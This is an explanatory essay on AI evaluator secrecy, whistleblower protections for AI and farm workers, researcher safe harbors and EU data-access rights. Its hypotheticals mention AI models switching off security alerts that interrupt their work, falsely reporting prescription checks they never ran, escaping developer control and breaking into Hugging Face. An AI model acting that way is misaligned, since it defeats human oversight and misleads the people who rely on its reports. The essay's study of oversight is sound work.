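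Anthropic had engaged these reviewers before it announced broader access on October 15. Six METR employees could work in its offices, and the company could not veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

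METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

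METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private version was less certain and called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

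Readers can also learn from the changes an evaluator makes during a review. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix explaining the differences. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also tried to mark conclusions that depended on non-public evidence. This helps readers see where they are relying on METR's word, although they still cannot check the evidence themselves.

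### When secrecy protects the public

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards. The developer needs time to repair the safeguards and may need to check whether the same method works on its other models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for withholding information from the public. The other reason it gives is that some information, such as details about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

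Commercial secrecy can also be justified on safety grounds. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a faster way to train models could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

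Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wrote that the science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI is immature and that companies have no settled methods for it. Evaluators of AI risk have to rely on judgment much more than accountants, who can check a company's books against known standards. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or develop better standards.

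Her argument is persuasive for test methods, error rates and descriptions of what went wrong, but weaker for a working attack. An evaluator could usually publish that a safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts without revealing the words she used. Delay is easier to justify than permanent silence, because most attacks become less dangerous once the developer has fixed the fault.

### An evaluator whom the developer forbids to publish

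Suppose an evaluator at a small nonprofit tests an unreleased coding model and finds that it sometimes switches off security alerts that interrupt its work. The developer plans to release the model in ten days, promises to fix the fault later, and refuses to let her publish the finding.

What she can publish depends mostly on her contract. If it lets the developer redact only confidential information, the developer might remove her logs and her description of the test environment. With terms like those METR had in November, she could still publish her conclusion and disclose that the developer had withheld the evidence for it. If the developer can approve or reject the whole report, she could breach the contract just by saying that she found a serious problem.

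She could publish anyway and argue that public policy should prevent a court from enforcing the promise, but she might lose. *Food Lion* helps her less than it would help an outside tester, because she specifically promised not to publish. The developer could also ask a judge to stop her, citing the order against the activists who recorded the National Abortion Federation's meetings after signing confidentiality agreements.

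Telling an American official in confidence is safer if she suspects that the company broke the law. She might suspect, for example, that it falsely told a government customer that the model never interferes with security tools. If it told investors the same thing, Rule 21F-17 would protect her contact with the SEC, since the rule covers any individual, not only employees. The British government's AI Security Institute may understand her technical findings better, but the trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States.

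She could also wait until the model is on sale and ask a colleague to test it as an ordinary customer. The colleague would need to find the fault without using her confidential results. METR's internal rules would make that easier to prove, because only the researchers directly involved receive information about unreleased models, and they use codenames for them, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But the developer's terms of service might forbid the new test, and customers would be using the faulty model in the meantime.

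The best time to solve the problem is before she signs. She could ask for the right to publish her conclusion after a fixed period, omitting only the details of an attack, and the right to announce that she had ended the work over a dispute about publication. A developer that disliked those terms could hire someone else. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how evaluators inside a company should report what they find. Until such standards exist, a new evaluator has little bargaining power, and Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators specifically.

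## Whistleblower laws: who may speak, about what and to whom

An employee or evaluator who has promised silence may still speak safely if a whistleblower law covers her disclosure. Such a law defines who may speak, about what, to whom and when, and a disclosure usually has to meet all four conditions. An engineer who warns the right official about a real danger may get no protection because the law doesn't cover her team. In Missouri, a farm worker can commit a crime by giving police evidence of cruelty two days late.

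### Missouri's 24-hour rule

Missouri's 2012 law applies to anyone who works where farm animals are kept. A worker who films what she believes is abuse or neglect must give the recording, unedited, to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. An intentional violation carries up to a year in jail.

The law makes a long undercover investigation very difficult, although it reads as animal protection and does not forbid filming or publishing. Suppose an investigator, on her second day, films a worker kicking a pig. She may keep a copy and go back to work, but if the police take the recording seriously they will contact the farm, and the owner will soon figure out who filmed it. He can then fire the worker and call the kick an isolated act before the investigator has time to show a pattern.

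Defenders of such laws reply that abuse should be stopped at once, and that an investigator who films beatings for six weeks lets the animals suffer during that time. In 2013, a Colorado sheriff took this argument further. Taylor Radig had filmed the rough handling of newborn calves for an animal-protection group, and he charged her with animal cruelty because the authorities did not receive her footage until about two months after she left the job. Prosecutors dropped the charge in January 2014.

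Defenders of Missouri's law are right that delays in reporting abuse can prolong suffering, but the law is badly designed to prevent delay because it doesn't require a worker who sees abuse without filming it to tell anyone. Child abuse laws require teachers and doctors to report what they suspect, whether or not they have a recording. A legislature worried mainly about delay could put a similar duty on every farm worker and manager. Tennessee's legislature passed a rule like Missouri's with a 48-hour deadline in 2013, but the state's attorney general called it constitutionally suspect and the governor vetoed it.

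California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets reporting deadlines for companies rather than employees. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This gives officials a quick warning without limiting how long employees can take to collect evidence. The weakness is that the company decides whether an event counts as an incident.

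### Telling the company first

Some rules require an employee to tell her employer before anyone else. The AI company employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter accepted a version of this, provided the company had an adequate channel for raising concerns. Such a rule can be worse for an investigation than Missouri's, because the evidence goes first to the employer, which has the most reason to hide it. Even so, an engineer who finds that a chatbot is revealing customers' messages should probably call the team that can switch it off before she writes to a regulator.

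New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, is a reasonable compromise. An employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it.

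The New York law also covers more subjects than most. Until 2022 an employee had to show that her employer had actually broken the law. She now needs only a reasonable belief that it broke the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations. The law was not written for AI, but it applies to AI developers. It protects their current and former employees in New York, and most individual contractors, but not if they go to a newspaper.

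### Food-safety whistleblowers

Since 2011 a federal law, 21 U.S.C. 399d, has protected employees of companies that make, process, pack, transport or store food. An employee may report a suspected violation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to her employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. If the company fires her for it, the Labor Department can order it to reinstate her with back pay.

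This law helps less on farms and in slaughterhouses than its title suggests. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act largely leaves meat and poultry to the Department of Agriculture, which inspects slaughterhouses under separate statutes. Section 399d does not protect a slaughterhouse worker who reports that cattle are conscious when colleagues cut their throats, because she is reporting a possible breach of the humane slaughter rules. It might protect her if she reported contaminated pet food made at the same plant, because the Food and Drug Administration regulates pet food.

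A dairy worker could similarly invoke the law if she reported illegal drug residues in milk, but probably not if she reported that a colleague had beaten a cow. The law covers reports about food safety, and cruelty does not always make food unsafe.

Section 399d also does not protect reports to a sheriff, though Missouri requires a farm worker who films abuse to give the recording to law enforcement, which will often mean the county sheriff. Missouri's whistleblower law protects some employees who report their employer's unlawful acts to the authorities, but the farm could argue that the worker who committed the abuse broke the law and the employer did not.

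### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects a small group of "covered employees," whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon clearly qualifies. An engineer who works on the payment system and accidentally sees the test results probably does not, although her evidence would be just as good.

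The subject matter is narrow too. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the law protects warnings of danger only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice in separate conversations would not meet the test, even if more than 50 of them died.

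The other way to qualify for protection is to report a violation of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A covered employee who learns that her company skipped a test it had promised to run can report the omission without estimating how many deaths it might cause. This protection may prove more useful in practice, because a skipped test is much easier to document than the risk of a future catastrophe.

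Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. They do not have to tell the company first. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The law forbids developers from adopting a contract or policy that would prevent a protected disclosure, so an employee does not have to wait for the company to enforce one.

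California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, fills some of the gaps. It protects employees of any kind who report suspected legal violations to the government or to a supervisor, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

### When Europeans may go public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people. It protects those who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including employees, freelancers, volunteers, job applicants and contractors' staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

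Under the Directive, a whistleblower may report to the company or go directly to a public authority. The Directive encourages her to try the company first if it can deal with the problem and she does not fear retaliation.

It also protects her if she goes to the public, including the press, under certain conditions:

- She has already reported to an authority, and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
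- She reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

A developer could release a dangerous model well before three months have passed, so the exception for imminent danger matters most for AI. But an employee who relies on it will lose her protection if a court later decides that her belief was unreasonable, and by then she cannot take back what she made public.

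An employee who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

The Directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. It does not cover a danger that the AI Act allows, whereas New York's law would protect a warning about one. On farms, the Directive is much stronger than its American counterparts because it expressly includes EU rules on animal welfare. A slaughterhouse worker in Spain who reports colleagues for cutting conscious animals has protection that section 399d does not give a worker in Iowa.

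### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) with four colleagues in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would let them report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over them or over the problem.

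The bill covers three subjects: any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced system, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government employees. Courts applying it have looked at how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A researcher's warning that AI may one day be dangerous would not meet the standard. The researcher would have a much better case if they reported that a particular model can defeat the controls of a particular test environment and that the company will connect it to the internet on Tuesday. Sayidali and colleagues give a similar example of an employee who foresaw an OpenAI model's July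 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and say that existing law would not clearly have protected her.

Unlike the whistleblower law for federal employees, S. 1792 requires a failure to respond appropriately to the danger being reported. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete this requirement. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that a company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defense.

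Their first objection is somewhat overstated. The bill protects reports of conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would need reasonable grounds, not proof, for believing that the danger was real and the response inadequate. The uncertainty about "appropriate" is a problem, though, because a manager can always say he was still looking into the danger.

The clause also creates a timing problem. Suppose an engineer discovers a danger, tells her manager the same day and is fired the next. When she spoke, the company had not yet failed to respond, so a literal reading might leave her first report unprotected. She could argue that firing her was the failure, but it came after she spoke. If Congress deleted the clause, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, a prompt internal warning would plainly be protected.

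### Remedies and the bar on waiver

Under S. 1792, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses and her legal costs.

The bill's procedure comes from a law protecting airline employees. The employee has to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report.

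The borrowed procedure could also cause employees to miss a deadline. S. 1792 allows up to six years for a lawsuit but sets no deadline for the initial complaint, so the airline law's 90-day limit may apply. A company could argue that an employee who waited four months had lost her claim. Congress could remove the doubt by stating a deadline in the bill.

Back pay is an awkward measure of loss at AI companies, where equity makes up much of what employees earn. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for Anthropic's engineers, which show median total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, doubling a year's salary would roughly replace that year's total pay. It would not replace stock an employee had already earned and then lost, or stock due to vest over several later years. The employee could claim those losses as ordinary damages,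 but a court might find the value of a private company's shares too speculative. Naming equity in the bill, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would be a simple fix.

The critics also worry about employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. For them, a victory after two years of litigation could come too late. The critics want the bill to allow temporary orders that would keep whistleblowers in their jobs while their cases continue. The airline procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement on preliminary findings, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders. But that procedure doesn't help an employee whose visa has already lapsed, so the critics' separate proposal for temporary permission to stay and work would add more protection than the temporary orders would.

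S. 1792 would bar contracts from waiving the rights it grants or forcing an employee into arbitration before she seeks relief. Gitau and colleagues read this as preventing a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who makes a protected disclosure. The sponsors probably intend that, but the bill is less explicit than the European Directive. The bill also would not punish a company for writing an agreement that appears to forbid such disclosures. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 does punish companies for writing agreements that appear to forbid reports about securities, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule for AI.

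The bill does not protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for those who had tried other channels without success, who faced an imminent and serious danger, or who reasonably expected retaliation or concealment. They concede that letting employees go directly to the public would be "unprecedented in the US", but this overstates the novelty, because the law covering federal employees can already protect disclosures to the press. In 2003 an air marshal, Robert MacLean, told a reporter that the government was canceling marshals' overnight missions despite a warning about hijackings. The government later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected its argument that he was unprotected because the law specifically prohibited his disclosure. Extending similar protection to employees of private AI companies would be new, but Congress could use the federal employees'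 law as a model.

### What became of the defense-bill amendment

S. 1792 has made little progress on its own. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee in support. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker last updated in June 2026, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to that committee in May 2025.

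That June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a 50–46 vote failed to bring the committee's version to the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO. The amendment therefore did not get the Senate floor vote its sponsors had hoped the defense bill would provide.

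POGO reported in September that the Senate might still debate its bill or go straight to negotiations with the House using the committee's text. In mid-October there was still no final law, only the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares. Negotiators could still add the whistleblower provisions to a compromise. If they do not, and S. 1792 does not pass separately before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

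*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, is a broader House proposal that also contains whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They consider S. 1792 stronger.

### The laws compared

The table sets out the four choices in each law. Missouri's imposes a duty to report, while the others protect people who choose to.

| Law | Who | About what | To whom | When |
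|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 2012 | Farm workers who film | Suspected abuse or neglect | Law enforcement | Within 24 hours |
| 21 U.S.C. 399d | Food companies' employees | Suspected breaches of the main federal food law | Employer, federal government, state attorney general | No set order |
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | No set order |
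| New York, section 740 | Employees and most individual contractors, current or former | Suspected illegality, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor, public bodies | Supervisor first, with exceptions |
| EU Directive, as applied to AI | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Company, authorities, sometimes the public | Going public has extra conditions |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Illegality, security gaps, or a danger the company has not dealt with | Company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | For a danger, apparently after the company fails to respond |

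### Five people who find the same fault

Suppose a developer is about to sell hospitals a model that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. In tests, the model sometimes reports that it has checked a prescription when it has not. A senior manager knows this and refuses to delay the release.

SB 53 gives little protection to an employee on the product team in California, because her job does not involve critical safety incidents and the model would harm patients one at a time. If she suspects that the company is lying to the hospitals, the state's older whistleblower law may protect a report to the authorities. New York would protect her better, because section 740 covers dangers to public health and lets her go directly to officials when she reasonably believes her supervisor knows and will not act. S. 1792 would give her similar protection in every state, since the manager's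 refusal is a clear failure to respond. None of these American laws would protect her if she called a newspaper. In Europe, the Directive would protect her for doing so if the fault broke the AI Act or another EU rule it covers, such as those on medical devices, and she reasonably believed that patients were in imminent danger.

**A contractor** whom the developer pays to run some of the tests falls outside SB 53, which covers only employees. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with critical risks, but the governor vetoed it. New York's law, the European Directive and S. 1792 would all protect an individual freelancer. S. 1792 named contractors before the defense-bill amendment did, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

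**A researcher at an evaluation organization** may know more about the fault than either of them, because the developer invited her organization to look for it. But she works for a nonprofit that tests the model without payment. Gitau and colleagues conclude that S. 1792 would not protect her against the developer. The bill's definition of an employer supports that conclusion, because it covers only those who pay for a person's work.

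S. 1792 could still help her against the nonprofit. It forbids any employer to punish an employee for reporting an AI violation, and it does not explicitly require the violation to be the employer's own. She could bring a claim if the nonprofit fired her to keep the developer happy, but neither she nor the nonprofit could bring one if the developer instead canceled the nonprofit's access.

Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended a law on corporate fraud to employees of a public company's private contractors. The precedent is imperfect because the employees in *Lawson* complained of retaliation by their own employers, whereas an evaluator also needs protection from a company that does not employ her. The European Directive comes closer to providing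 this. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it also forbids retaliation, such as canceling a contract early, against an organization connected with the whistleblower through her work. An unpaid evaluator would still have to persuade a court that her organization's relationship with the developer qualified.

**An unpaid outside tester** might find the fault by using the finished product. None of the American laws in the table would protect her, and the Directive would not normally cover someone who tested the model as a hobby. A university researcher could argue that she learned of the fault through her work, though the Directive mainly concerns retaliation within a working relationship. The tester has no job at the developer to lose, and usually no confidentiality agreement, so she can give her results to officials or reporters. But she risks losing her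 account or being sued over how she tested. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC's program has long rewarded tips from outsiders, and a reward might pay for her time, though it would not restore her account.

**An undercover investigator** who took a job at the developer to report on it is an employee too. S. 1792 does not make protection depend on why she applied, and the Directive's preamble says that a whistleblower's motives should not matter. If she told a regulator about the fault and the company fired her for it, she would have a claim in principle.

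The company would say that it fired her for lying on her application. Under S. 1792, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even without her report. That might be easy if it had fired others for similar lies, and harder if it had learned of her lie months earlier and acted only after she called the regulator. Even if she won, a court might refuse to reinstate her and might end her back pay on the date the company discovered the lie. The Supreme Court took that approach in a 1995 discrimination case in which an employer discovered a worker's misconduct after firing the worker.

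S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts, which would matter in a state that copied Iowa's ban on lying to get a job and applied it to AI companies. If a whistleblower broke that law to get hired, the company would argue that everything she learned came from a crime. She could answer that the bill requires only her report to be lawful, not her job application. The Directive would protect her from liability for breaking secrecy, but not for a separate crime she committed to get the information.

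She would be worse off on a farm. In Missouri, the 24-hour rule would bind her as an employee from her first day, whatever her reason for taking the job. If she filmed cruelty while working in a slaughterhouse, the federal food-safety law would usually not protect her for reporting it. Nor would that law protect her for giving the footage to a television station, even if it showed contaminated food.

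## Rights of access for researchers, inspectors and the public

Whistleblower laws do little for outside testers. A safe harbor, which is a promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions, may help them more, but they must still find the evidence themselves. An access program lets selected people see systems or data for as long as the company agrees. A statutory right of access makes the company open its records even to people it dislikes. On a farm, an invited journalist can stay only while the owner permits it, whereas an inspector has a legal right to enter.

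### The safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for a legal promise not to sue researchers and a technical promise not to close their accounts. A company that made only one of these promises could still take the other action against a researcher.

Under the legal promise, the company would treat good-faith research as authorized access under the CFAA and would not bring a copyright claim against researchers for bypassing technical protections. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

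Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize the researcher's account, offer a transparent appeal, and restore her access if it had suspended her for good-faith work. It would also agree not to limit research just because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report the problem and delete her copies. Within those limits, she could study any behavior the usage policy forbids and publish what she found.

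The protection depends on a researcher's conduct, so she would not need a university post to qualify. Calling himself a researcher would not protect an attacker, because he would break the conditions as soon as he misused an answer. But a company can judge conduct only afterward, while its filters have to block or allow a request immediately.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Each organization would answer for any misuse by the researchers it approved, which would probably make it wary of those it did not know. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

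Under the proposal, the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company must not be the sole judge of a tester's good faith. A developer has most reason to question a tester's motives just after she has embarrassed it. An independent reviewer or a court could instead look at what she asked the model, when she reported the fault and how long she waited to publish.

A company can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but it cannot excuse a crime, such as generating illegal images to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore also want governments to protect some of this testing, as the Justice Department's 2022 policy does for security research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

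### HackerOne's standard promise

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also agrees to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support the researcher if a third party pursues a claim.

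The promise covers tests of a model's behavior, unintended outputs, robustness and ways around its safeguards, which is broader than security research. But HackerOne's guidance describes good-faith AI research only in outline, while it defines good-faith security research in detail. A researcher studying political bias might therefore have to argue that her work qualifies as good-faith AI research.

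Like Longpre and colleagues, the guidance says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. It also says a company may not remove the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult best practices and standards, but the guidance does not specify who would settle the dispute.

The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls and has already listed for testing. A hospital that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model can promise not to sue over tests of the chatbot, but it cannot stop OpenAI from objecting to what the tester did to the underlying model. The commitments HackerOne announced also do not include keeping a researcher's account open, which was half of what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

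HackerOne sells testing services, and only its customers can adopt its AI promise, so it profits if more companies invite testers. That is no reason to distrust the wording, which is better for researchers than what most developers offer. However, HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to adopt the promise separately.

### Access that a company can withdraw

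OpenAI chooses the outside testers in its network, commissions their work and decides which projects they get. Some may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programs. Applicants without such contacts might never hear back.

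Publication rules vary. In its policy on security flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. This is reasonable when attackers could use the flaw. A company with an access program seldom needs to forbid publication, because it can choose not to invite a researcher back.

Social media companies have ended entire programs that gave outsiders access to their data. Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta shut down its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Journalists had used CrowdTangle to show which political posts were most popular on Facebook, which sometimes embarrassed Meta. A company may end a program for other reasons, such as cost or privacy, and outsiders can rarely prove that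 an unwelcome finding was the cause.

### How a researcher requests data under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this voluntary access mandatory. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services.

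Researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public, and those at nonprofits can qualify as well as academics. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to scrape public posts. With the DSA, as with the Consumer Review Fairness Act, a legislature had overridden a private contract.

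Non-public data, such as a company's internal measurements, requires a longer procedure that opened in October 2025:

1. The researcher writes an application. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also explain why she needs the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
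2. She sends the application to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, either in her own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. Only the coordinator at the company's base can approve it. For most large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If the coordinator approves, she becomes a "vetted researcher", and the coordinator sends the company a reasoned request for the data on her behalf, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).
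4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.
5. The company provides the data under conditions that the coordinator sets, such as use on a secure computer. Detailed rules from the European Commission let companies suggest conditions but do not make the suggestions binding.

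The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to platform data, and testers in the United States have no comparable right. The company does not approve the researcher's paper and cannot refuse her access because her last study was critical. If it refuses to comply, the European Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, can end her access only if she no longer meets the conditions.

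The procedure is demanding, however. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied on the day the portal opened for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Nearly four months later, the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of seven grounds. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that the team had not even proved that its members were researchers, though they worked full-time at two Dutch universities, because the documents were not in an official language of Ireland. The team had also not said enough about its data security, its independence from commercial interests or why it needed so much data.

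Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Applicants at a large university can follow this advice, but independent testers are not allowed to apply.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, still no application had been approved, according to notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services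 Act*, 2026).

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first AI chatbot on the Commission's list (Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027, so nobody can yet use Article 40 to demand data from the company.

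Researchers can already use Article 40 of the DSA to study AI inside services designated earlier. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, applied for Google's data as soon as the procedure opened. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at Google's AI-written summary. According to Agence Europe, the Commission has also said that the DSA could cover large AI models built into a designated service. That would seem to include Grok on X.

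The Commission has not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. If the duties apply only to search, a researcher could request data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but not on how it answers a suicidal teenager without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

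The DSA also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by offering only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. A chatbot's most revealing records are often its conversations, in which people describe illnesses and debts, so OpenAI would have a genuine privacy reason to withhold them. A coordinator could address this concern by having the company run the researcher's analysis and release only the totals, but the researcher would then have to trust the company to run it properly.

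### Audits and safety reports

The DSA also requires designated services to have an independent audit every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The company must then publish the audit report and its own risk assessment within three months. It may remove confidential information and details that would create security weaknesses, but regulators get the full versions. The public may not see ChatGPT's first audit report until 2028.

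The EU's AI Act gives regulators more access than the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand access to a powerful general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to test it. Many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their riskiest models, while the public is entitled to a summary at most. They also agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

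Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. In the report, the developer must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it may report that it used none. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

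Other SB 53 reports go only to the state. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law exempts both from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report that combines the incidents and anonymizes the companies.

### Cameras in English slaughterhouses

England similarly gives regulators more access to slaughterhouse footage than it gives the public. Since 2018, every slaughterhouse there has had to run cameras wherever live animals are present and keep the footage for 90 days. Official veterinarians, who enforce welfare rules inside the plants, can watch it on request, but the public has no right to see it.

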